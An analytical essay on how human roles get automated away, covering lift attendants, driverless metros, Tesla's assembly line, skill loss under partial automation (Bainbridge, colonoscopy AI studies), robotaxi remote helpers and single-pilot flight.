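The usual explanation for why lifts kept their attendants for so long is that passengers were afraid to ride without them. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, says that people walked into the first driverless lifts in about 1900, saw no attendant, and walked out. In his account, the turning point was a 1945 strike by New York's attendants, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners then demanded a change. Manufacturers ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers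 pressing the buttons, and fitted lifts with recorded voices and a big red stop button.

People did fear lifts without attendants. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 report in *The New Yorker* that owners were keeping attendants in new automatic lifts until tenants got used to pressing the buttons. But the early machines were also inadequate. Before 1925 a driverless lift answered one call at a time, so it could not have handled the morning rush in a skyscraper. Otis was selling lifts that could manage a busy office building without attendants by about 1950. According to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011), the first new office building to have them was the Atlantic Refining Company's in Dallas. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that one such system cost only 2½% more to install than lifts with attendants. With the technical problems solved and the price so close,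 the savings on wages would soon have persuaded owners to remove attendants even without a strike.

Attendants also provided security, which no engineer had set out to automate. In a newspaper report collected by Pessimists Archive, the president of a union local with 4,000 lift workers argued that attendants could have prevented robberies and assaults in apartment houses. Some of that work moved to other people. A 1960s press report reproduced by Realtime1960s describes a doorman who watched the lifts on screens in the lobby and threw out a man he didn't recognise. According to the same report, the Empire State Building planned to dismiss 65 of its 100 attendants and recover the $2 million cost of its new lifts within five years.

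Faults went to an engineer. If a Westinghouse lift of the 1950s broke down, a recorded voice told passengers to press the alarm bell.

### The driverless metro

A metro driver keeps the train to a safe speed, stops it at the platform, works the doors and watches the track. The industry grades metro lines by how much of this a person still does. At grade 2, the train drives itself between stations, and a driver in the cab operates the doors and takes over if something fails. At grade 3, an attendant replaces the driver and need not sit at the front. At grade 4, trains run with no operating staff on board, according to UITP, the international association of public transport.

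UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counted 2,279 km of grade 4 line in 60 cities at the end of 2023. That was 11% of the world's metro length and about 116 (14%) of its 831 lines. Riyadh has since opened six more lines, totalling 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros*. But a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, cited in Rolling Stock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030*, counted only 1,686 km in 2023.

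Automated metros have grown fast, but more slowly than planned. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) put their total length at 1,026 km in December 2018 and projected that it would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to schedule. By UITP's later count, it slightly more than doubled.

Metros suit automation because their separate track already provided most of the controlled environment that driverless trains need. The main weak point is the platform edge, where people can fall or climb onto the rails. Platform doors prevent this by opening only when a train is stopped behind them. Some lines instead use sensors that stop the trains if something lands on the track. Signalling equipment keeps trains a safe distance apart, so a train doesn't have to detect the one in front.

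A driverless train can stop by itself when it breaks down, but hundreds of passengers in a dark tunnel won't wait indefinitely, and some may force the doors and walk along the track. In 2025, UITP published a paper on this "spontaneous evacuation" from driverless lines. Control centre staff therefore have to talk to the passengers, stop other trains and send somebody to help. Removing the driver also adds work that drivers didn't do, such as cybersecurity. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, published by RATP Dev, which operates such lines, warns that more connected systems are more exposed to cyberattack.

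Many driverless metro lines have never had drivers, so they had no driver's role to remove. Older lines in Paris and Nuremberg, which their operators converted in the 2010s, are better evidence that a role can be removed. Conversion is a large undertaking. *Metro Automation*, a Community of Metros study of operators' experience, covers platform doors, other passenger safety equipment, staffing and emergency management.

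### Who does the work now

The table applies the six roles from the boiler example to an ordinary local call, a modern lift and a grade 4 metro.

| Role | Local telephone call | Passenger lift | Grade 4 metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Switch | Motors and powered doors | Train |
| Deciding | Caller picks the number; switch finds the route | Passenger picks the floor; controller picks the car and the order of stops | Automatic control, following a timetable |
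| Monitoring | Equipment and service inspectors | Interlocks and door sensors; sometimes a doorman with a screen | Signalling, and staff in the control centre |
| Handling exceptions | Remaining operators | Engineer, called by the alarm | Control centre, and staff sent to the train |
| Maintaining and redesigning | Mechanics and engineers | Lift engineers and manufacturers | Maintenance crews and suppliers |
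| Setting goals and answering for results | Telephone company and its regulator | Building owner | City and operator |

In all three cases, nobody is paid any longer to do the acting or most of the deciding. Customers took over some of this work, but pressing a button takes no longer than telling an attendant which floor you want. Monitoring is now mostly automatic. Other people handle exceptions and maintenance, and there are far fewer of them per call or journey than there were operators, attendants and drivers.

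### What the removals had in common

Each job consisted mainly of one repeated task with a short list of possible requests: a number, a floor or the next station. Bank tellers, by contrast, did more than hand out money, and cash machines did not eliminate them. Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) quotes the economist David Autor, who notes that the number of American cash machines quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to about 550,000 between 1980 and 2010.

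Automation was also easier because one organisation controlled nearly everything that had to change. AT&T even manufactured its own telephones. A building's owner controls both the lift shaft and the doors, and a metro system can match its trains to its platforms. All three had enough traffic to repay the investment. A broken telephone switch or a stuck lift usually leaves most of the others working, but a stalled train blocks the trains behind it, which is one reason metros still keep staff ready to reach it.

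Tesla had several of these advantages when it tried to automate most Model 3 assembly at its factory in Fremont, California. It owned the building, designed both the car and much of the production line, and planned to make 5,000 cars a week, but it missed its targets. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told CBS News that the company had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it didn't work. He wrote on Twitter that "humans are underrated" and that "excessive automation" had been his mistake.

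On a call with investors the next month, Musk described a robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. People can handle limp material easily, but the robot often failed to pick up a mat or misplaced it, and the line kept stopping. Musk later said that tests had found no difference in cabin noise with and without the mats, so Tesla stopped fitting them, which eliminated the role along with the task.

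A car assembly line has hundreds of different tasks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. Suppose a line has 100 stations in a row, each of which works 99.5% of the time, with no spare parts waiting between them. If faults are independent, the whole line runs only 0.995^100, or about 61%, of the time. An equally reliable lift is out of order only 0.5% of the time. Tesla also relied on new, unproven machines at many stations. AT&T waited until its switches were as fast and accurate as its operators, and lift owners could keep an attendant in the car while the controls improved. So a single owner and high volume aren't enough. The machine also has to be reliable before the person leaves, and its remaining failures mustn't stop other machines.

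The three successes show that machines can take over a human role and keep doing the work through decades of faults. They don't show that this is possible for human roles in general, partly because they were chosen for having succeeded. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) used a less selective sample, the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census. By 2010, according to Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, automation was the main reason for the disappearance of only one, the lift attendant. That count shows how unusual the attendant's case was, but it misses partial removals such as the telephone operator's and stops in 2010, so it doesn't show that other jobs are safe.

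The bigger gap in the evidence is in the lower half of the table. Each time a role was removed, other people still had to handle exceptions, make repairs and take responsibility, and none of the three industries has yet managed without them. The general claim that human roles can be designed out step by step also needs cases where these remaining roles have disappeared.

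## Does partial automation make the remaining human less able to help?

The telephone operators who kept their jobs after dialling arrived stayed good at difficult calls because they handled them all day. Someone who watches a machine that nearly always works gets no such practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can leave a person with its hardest part while taking away what made them able to do it. If she is right, designing out a role step by step can erode the remaining person's skill without anyone noticing until something fails.

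### Bainbridge's argument

Her main subject was process plants, where operators control things like temperature, pressure and flow. In her argument, the designer regards operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate". Nobody picked those tasks because they suit a person or fit together. They usually consist of watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling somebody more experienced.

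An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people acquire it mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at the moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone responding to an alarm can't. Because an alarm usually means that something unusual has happened, the person who takes over needs more skill than an ordinary shift would demand.

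Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If the owner installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, no person can verify its decisions in real time.

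The problem grows as automation improves. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, but the most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have.

The argument combines several losses that happen at different speeds. Attention lapses within half an hour. An operator loses track of the plant's state soon after giving up control. Skill decays over months or years. Evidence for one loss isn't evidence for the others.

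How quickly a person must step in also matters. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, she thinks the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her argument therefore applies best to systems that can't simply stop, such as aircraft, and to failures that leave a person a little time but not much. A remote helper who restarts a car waiting safely at the kerb is in a better position, since people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers".

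### Experiments on taking over

Researchers call the difficulty of resuming control the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is slightly misleading, because the person is usually still supervising the system, or "on the loop". Strauch's 2017 paper, also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes early experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one.

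In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and then made it fail. People who had been less aware of the situation took longer to reach decisions on their own. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who is given a route can accept it without comparing the alternatives, as they would have to do when choosing one themselves. The result is mainly about awareness, because a laboratory task is too short for a long-established skill to decay.

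A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely performance followed that order. A score of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score |
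|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These scores measure how consistent the effects were, not how large, so a score of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. Results after a failure also varied a lot. Five of the nine experiments found that more automation made takeover worse, and the other four found little effect or a slight benefit. Two of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found that it improved with more automation.

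The meta-analysis also suggests that problems begin when automation goes beyond gathering and analysing information and also chooses what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the score was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. This fits the idea that choosing actions themselves keeps people alert. But only two of the six appear to have measured takeover, so the −0.90 is worth following up but is weak evidence.

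Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. In their view, simple and complex technologies differ in kind, and the behaviour of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. Most of the 18 experiments used students, although the three that used trained operators showed a similar pattern. The question could also be tested outside the laboratory, in cars that steer themselves while the driver supervises. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on these cars as mixed. For example, some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving.

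### Endoscopists with and without AI

Loss of skill takes longer to study, because researchers have to follow the same people at work for months. Colonoscopy offers a good opportunity to do this. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination, and a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

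*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

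Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was to blame. There are several other candidates:

- **Different patients.** The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Adenomas are rarer in younger people and commoner in men, so these differences pull in opposite directions. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.
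- **Season and other trends.** The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and changes over time among the possible explanations.
- **Workload.** The doctors performed 795 of the examinations counted in the study before the software arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI. Busier doctors may find less.
- **Chance.** In remarks published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They saw the overall result as a genuine change in behaviour, but a centre that had an unusually good autumn would tend to fall back in any case.

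Even if the effect is real, doctors may be redirecting their effort rather than losing ability. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in a letter about the study. With software to detect growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on making sure the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In a published reply, the Polish team described its work as "hypothesis-generating".

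A Norwegian trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
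|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the software was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. The software had also made no measurable difference to what these doctors found while it was on, which suggests they weren't relying on it much.

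Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect might be a habit that wears off. Eye-tracking research cited in the debates over both papers found that people's eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. Doctors who have learned to wait for a marker may keep waiting when they work without the software.

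Even a temporary drop in doctors' unaided performance would matter when measuring the benefit of AI. The Polish team notes that if doctors in a trial's control group also use AI on other days, they may perform worse without it than they otherwise would have, which exaggerates the benefit of AI. If the drop really is six points, most of an eight-point advantage over such a control group would only restore what the doctors had lost.

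### How a better machine can make a worse system

Suppose a machine fails once in 100 cases and the person watching it catches 90% of the failures. One failure per 1,000 cases gets through. Engineers then improve the machine until it fails once in 500 cases, but the person, who now sees far fewer failures, catches only 40% of them. Now 1.2 failures per 1,000 cases get through, slightly more than before the improvement.

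| Machine fails | Person catches | Uncaught failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 cases | 90% | 1.0 |
| Once in 500 cases | 40% | 1.2 |
| Once in 10,000 cases | Nobody is watching | 0.1 |

The uncaught rate is p × (1 − c), where p is the machine's failure rate and c is the share of failures the person catches. The machine in the second row fails a fifth as often as the first, but the person misses 60% of its failures instead of 10%, so the system as a whole is slightly worse. The machine in the third row is so reliable that, even without the person, the system is ten times safer than the first.

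A company that accepts only changes that reduce total failures would stay at the first row, even though the third is much better. Telephone switching had a similar obstacle with cost, because automating one task could lose money unless the company automated others with it.

These percentages are invented, and the dip appears only if the person's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the machine's failure rate shrinks. If the person in the second row still caught more than half of the failures, the change would be an improvement. In the Polish study, unaided detection fell by about a fifth. As a rough guide, a similar fall would take a catch rate of 90% down to 71%, leaving about 0.6 uncaught failures per 1,000 cases in the second row, fewer than in the first. Loss of skill would therefore have to be considerably worse than in the Polish study to cancel out a fivefold improvement in the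 machine.

Operators may also catch a smaller share of failures even if they are as skilled as ever. Engineers tend to fix common and obvious failures first, so those that remain are stranger and harder to spot.

People also make mistakes when they intervene. Someone who watched the machine in the third row and caught 40% of its failures would prevent one failure in every 25,000 cases. If their wrong interventions caused failures more often than that, they would make the system less safe.

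### Skipping the middle

One response to the dip is to avoid the second row. *To automate or not to automate* (2023), a review in the journal *Ergonomics*, proposes the "cliff-edge" principle that designers should restrain what a technology does until it can take over a task completely. Until then, a person should stay in control, with technology helping to solve particular problems. The review claims that anything between human control and automatic control "only causes problems for system performance".

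The experiments offer some support. The 2014 meta-analysis found no moderate level of automation that brought the benefits without some risk of the human taking over less well, which undermines the common advice to settle for a medium level. But the claim that partial automation "only causes problems" goes too far. AI raised detection rates in the randomised trials of colonoscopy with a doctor still in charge, and it helped the less experienced doctors in Norway. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) found that pilots in a simulated attack mission responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon's release than when everything was automatic. This favours keeping a pilot active if there has to be one, but it doesn't show how the system would perform without a pilot.

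Waiting has drawbacks too. Suppose people doing the whole job by hand would make five errors in 1,000 cases. Both partly automated arrangements in the table are much better than that, so waiting for the third row means about four extra errors per 1,000 cases in the meantime. Engineers also have less to learn from if nobody uses the machine, because it isn't exposed to exceptions. They can run it alongside a person without letting it act and compare its choices with the person's, which keeps the person in practice. This works less well for tasks like driving, where each action changes what happens next and a recording can't show how the machine's own choice would have turned out.

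The principle fits stepwise automation because it applies to tasks, not whole jobs. Lift manufacturers used a motor to level the car with each floor while attendants still worked the doors, and neither task required a person to supervise a machine closely. Designers can therefore remove a role in stages if each stage automates a complete task. Driving is harder to divide this way because someone who has handed over the steering still has to watch the road.

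### The near-perfect trap

A system may also get stuck partway to full automation, as Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation*, an essay on a blog about economics and resilience, explains. When a company automates most of a job, the first people to monitor the machine are experts who learned by doing the work. They cope well, and are often keen to automate more. Their successors have only monitored the machine, so they never become experts. When they mishandle a failure, the company takes this as proof that people are unreliable and automates further.

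By then it is hard to go back. Suppose the system in the second row of the table has stalled, and its owner returns to the older machine, hoping to get people involved again. That machine fails once in 100 cases, but its operators now catch only 40% of the failures, so six failures per 1,000 cases go uncaught instead of 1.2. Improving the newer machine slightly, so that it fails once in 600 cases, would bring the rate back to one in 1,000. At every point more automation looks better, even if the machine never becomes good enough to work alone.

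Macroresilience concedes that the loss of skill would be "just a temporary blip" if the machine did eventually become good enough, as telephone switches and lifts did. The Norwegian trial is mildly encouraging on the separate question of whether people can recover lost skills. But every doctor in it had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and the Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Neither study included anyone who had learned the job with the software always on, and those people are the essay's concern. An owner who wanted to undo the automation would at least have to retrain the operators before changing the machine.

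### Keeping people able to help

The oldest remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impossible, training them on simulators. Some operators evidently wanted the practice, since at one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop workers switching it to manual. For colonoscopy, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. Separate records would at least reveal a decline in skill before a failure exposed it. But some patients would lose whatever benefit the software offers, unless doctors practiced on a simulator.

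A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Training can also leave out essential information, as in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents that Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) discuss in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. Software that the pilots didn't know about pushed the nose down, and Boeing had insisted that pilots who flew earlier 737s needed no further training. More manual flying might have helped the pilots somewhat, but they would not have learned from it that the software existed.

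Another remedy is adaptive allocation, in which control passes between human and machine according to the situation or the operator's state. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributes many of automation's bad effects to designers who fix the division of work in advance. Evidence for the remedy is limited. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people alternated between manual control and one of five levels of automation, and the share of time under automation ranged from none to all. The timing strongly affected their workload but had little effect on their awareness or performance. The experiment was not designed to test whether manual periods preserve skills over the years.

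Designers can also leave the choice of action to the person, as the meta-analysis would suggest. This gives up some of what automation offers. If an operator has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use a method and speed the operator can follow, even if a better method exists. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

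Another approach is to have fewer people help more machines. Commenting on the Macroresilience essay, Steve Waldman asked whether one pilot overseeing 50 drones would intervene often enough to stay skilled. If each drone needs help once in 500 flights, a pilot overseeing 50 gets a request about once every ten rounds of flights, instead of once every 500. The essay's author replied that this probably works if the pilot is on call and the drones send for help, but that nobody can actively monitor an unlimited number. Waymo's remote agents are mostly on call, and they get plenty of practice at the kinds of problem cars report. But a car that fails without detecting it sends no request, so adding cars gives the agents no practice at noticing those failures.

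## Will unforeseen events always need a person?

In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke. One of them had driven into the scene of an emergency. A few months earlier, Waymo issued a similar recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports both recalls, along with trouble at closed roads, construction zones and police standoffs.

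Engineers can train a car to recognise smoke and floodwater, but something else will turn up that they didn't think of. The strongest argument against the general claim, that any role in any given system can be designed out, starts from this fact. It has four steps:

1. In open surroundings, such as city streets, events keep happening that nobody listed beforehand.
2. A fixed design copes only with the events that its designers listed.
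3. A system that has to keep working therefore needs some part that adapts to everything else.
4. Only a person can do that.

If all of this is true, any system that works in the open will always need somebody, at least on call.

### Where the argument comes from

Langlois distinguishes parametric variation, which comes from a known menu, from structural variation, which doesn't. A machine can learn to sort square, round and triangular pegs, because those shapes are on the menu. His examples of structural variation are a whale and a bowl of petunias coming down the assembly line. Computers have made it cheap to offer long menus. Dell customers could choose among many processors and drives, but couldn't have anything Dell didn't offer. Langlois expects people to keep handling structural variation, because humans evolved to do many things competently, if slowly.

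He argues from comparative advantage, not from a claim that machines never could. People get the tasks at which they are least bad relative to machines, even if machines are better at everything. In an example he borrows from Simon, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, so a firm should end up with a smaller share of bookkeepers and a larger share of stenographers. The argument predicts which jobs people will hold, and that prediction could come true even in an economy where many individual systems run unattended.

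In 2002, Langlois also named truck driving as a varied job that people were likely to keep, and he thought American roads would be costly to automate because they were designed for human drivers. Aurora now runs trucks day and night with nobody at the wheel. One bad example doesn't refute his argument, but it shows that machines can take over work that a careful observer expected people to keep.

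*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to look after itself, always depends on the situation. A household thermostat needs no help indoors, but it was not designed to work outside in Antarctica. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. Because a mistake would have been so serious, NASA gave its early Mars rovers less freedom than they could have handled and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. Conversely, an owner who lets a car drive unsupervised into smoke has given it more freedom than its abilities justify.

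Bradshaw and colleagues argue that software can work very well within the limits its designers planned for but "fail miserably" when the context changes. They say people make the whole system adaptable because they are better at observing, learning and reading context. In 2013 they expected this difference to last "for the foreseeable future", but that is a forecast, not a proof. They also point out that no person is competent in every situation. Even a Navy SEAL, who seems extremely self-reliant, depends on his team. This supports the view that any agent sometimes needs help from another, but it doesn't show whether the other agent has to be a person.

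In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), David Mindell, a historian of technology and engineer at MIT, rejected the idea that machines advance in a straight line from human operation through remote control to full autonomy. He drew on fields such as undersea exploration, spaceflight and aviation, where people had moved further from the machines and changed what they did but remained involved. His cases are a good reason not to assume that full autonomy will follow because the earlier steps did. They can't show that it is impossible, since they only cover machines up to 2015.

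### How many surprises are left

Whether engineers can work through the list of rare events until almost nothing is left depends on how many kinds of event there are and how rare each kind is. Waymo says its vehicles had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of July 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of awkward event, each of which happens on average once in 100 million miles. Together they happen once in 100,000 miles, so a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about 40 each week. If events occur independently, each kind has about a 7% chance (e^(−2.7)) of not having occurred after 270 million miles. About 67 kinds would then remain unseen, and about three of the week's 40 events would be of a kind not seen before.

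Now suppose there are 10,000 kinds of event, each happening once in a billion miles. The fleet still meets 40 events a week, but the chance that it has never met a particular kind is e^(−0.27), or about 76%, so most of the events are new to it.

| Kinds of event | Each happens once in | Events per week | New to the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 40 | About 3 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 40 | About 31 |

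These numbers are invented. A company could find out which row it resembles by tracking what share of its exceptions are of a kind it has never logged. If the share keeps falling, the engineers are working through a finite list. If it stays high, adding to the list won't help much, and the engineers need responses that work for events nobody has seen.

A machine with a fixed design can handle some events that its designers didn't list. They can make it stop safely, or have it sort events into broader kinds. A car that slows down whenever it can't see far enough treats smoke, steam and a dust storm as the same event, while smoke is new to a car with separate routines for fog and rain. The number of kinds in the table therefore depends partly on the machine, and better software can reduce it before anyone has encountered the events.

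The number can also go back up. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", according to which people exploit any improvement in a system to make it do more, or do it faster. Robotaxi companies have used improvements to expand. The world's commercial fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles in roughly 20 cities, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in Salvador (2026), *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*. Surprises will very likely continue as long as companies keep moving into unfamiliar places, and it remains to be settled who or what will deal with them.

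### What robotaxi helpers do

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the system matches it with a human agent certified for that type of request. The agent may simply check whether the car is occupied or clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software keeps driving throughout and may reject the advice. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. Waymo described this process in a letter to Senator Markey, which his office published with Aurora's.

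The other companies describe similar arrangements, except that Tesla's helpers can take direct control as a last resort. They may do so only if the car is stationary or barely moving, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Zoox's helpers monitor the fleet, whereas Waymo's don't watch any vehicles and respond only to requests. So if a Waymo car misinterprets a scene without flagging any uncertainty, none of Waymo's helpers is expected to notice.

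The companies wouldn't tell Markey how often the helpers intervene, and Waymo's published figures are consistent with a range of rates wide enough to support both enthusiasts and sceptics. If all of its 70 or so agents on duty were busy around the clock and each answer took 30 seconds, they would give 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would give one every 28 miles.

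*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It would if the cars needed that help, but some of Waymo's requests are optional, so a raw count would include help the cars could have done without. A more useful figure would be the number of times a car would have stayed stuck or done something wrong without an answer.

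Remote helpers can't deal with sudden events. The median one-way delay between a car and Waymo's American centres is 150 milliseconds, and for centres abroad it is 250 milliseconds. The agent then needs some seconds to look and reply. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters less for advice, but the car itself has to brake for a child or adapt when a mattress falls off a lorry, because a person in another state would respond too late.

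| Response needed within | Who or what adapts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A second | Car | Something falls into the road |
| Seconds or minutes | Car, sometimes with a remote helper | Unusual road closure |
| Minutes or hours | Waymo's event team, police, tow crew | Collision |
| Weeks or months | Engineers | Recall over smoke |

The car already works alone in the first row, where a person would seem hardest to replace because there is no time to consult anybody. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Engadget puts the institute's figure at roughly 65%. In July 2026 federal regulators cleared the way for some robotaxis without steering wheels, as ABC News reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*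 (2026). A passenger in a car like that couldn't take over the steering.

Crash statistics leave out much of what goes wrong in the slower rows. Streetsblog USA mentions robotaxis that block emergency crews or pass school buses, and says that in July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Many of these situations are hard because the driver has to work out what somebody means. For example, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light, and a driver has to understand that the wave overrides the light.

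People usually handle unforeseen events well, which is why the companies employ them, but they also make mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Markey's office uses the case to question whether the cars would reject dangerous advice, but it also shows a person misjudging a scene from a distance. One incident can't establish an error rate for helpers or cars, but any machine that might replace the helpers should be compared with how well people do the job in practice, including their mistakes.

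### One pilot instead of two

An aircraft can't stop mid-flight, so the response to an unforeseen event must come within minutes at most. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights with more than nine passenger seats and on all commercial jets. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about two ways of flying with fewer pilots at the controls. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other slept. In "single-pilot operations", a later step, one pilot would fly from take-off to landing.

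EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess the risks. They reviewed earlier work, interviewed people in the industry, ran a large survey and put crews through two experiments in Airbus simulators. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for the arrangement in which one pilot sleeps. It listed five main areas of concern:

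- detecting that a pilot has become incapacitated
- fatigue and drowsiness
- sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking
- cross-checks, in which each pilot catches the other's errors
- physiological needs, such as going to the toilet

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, show how some of these problems would arise. Under present guidance, a pilot may nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Under the manufacturers' plan, a pilot would rest for 120 to 150 minutes and so have more to catch up on. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. It caused no measurable loss of performance in the simulator crews, but they had difficulty working as a team again when a problem cut the rest short. Most participants in one experiment also had trouble sticking to the recovery period after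 waking. Several pilots thought a fixed period was unrealistic, particularly for a captain who wakes when the aircraft is in trouble.

The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the new systems that would brief and support the crew, so nobody could estimate how well these would work. "Cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" therefore means that part of the evidence was missing, not that the researchers showed the idea to be unsafe.

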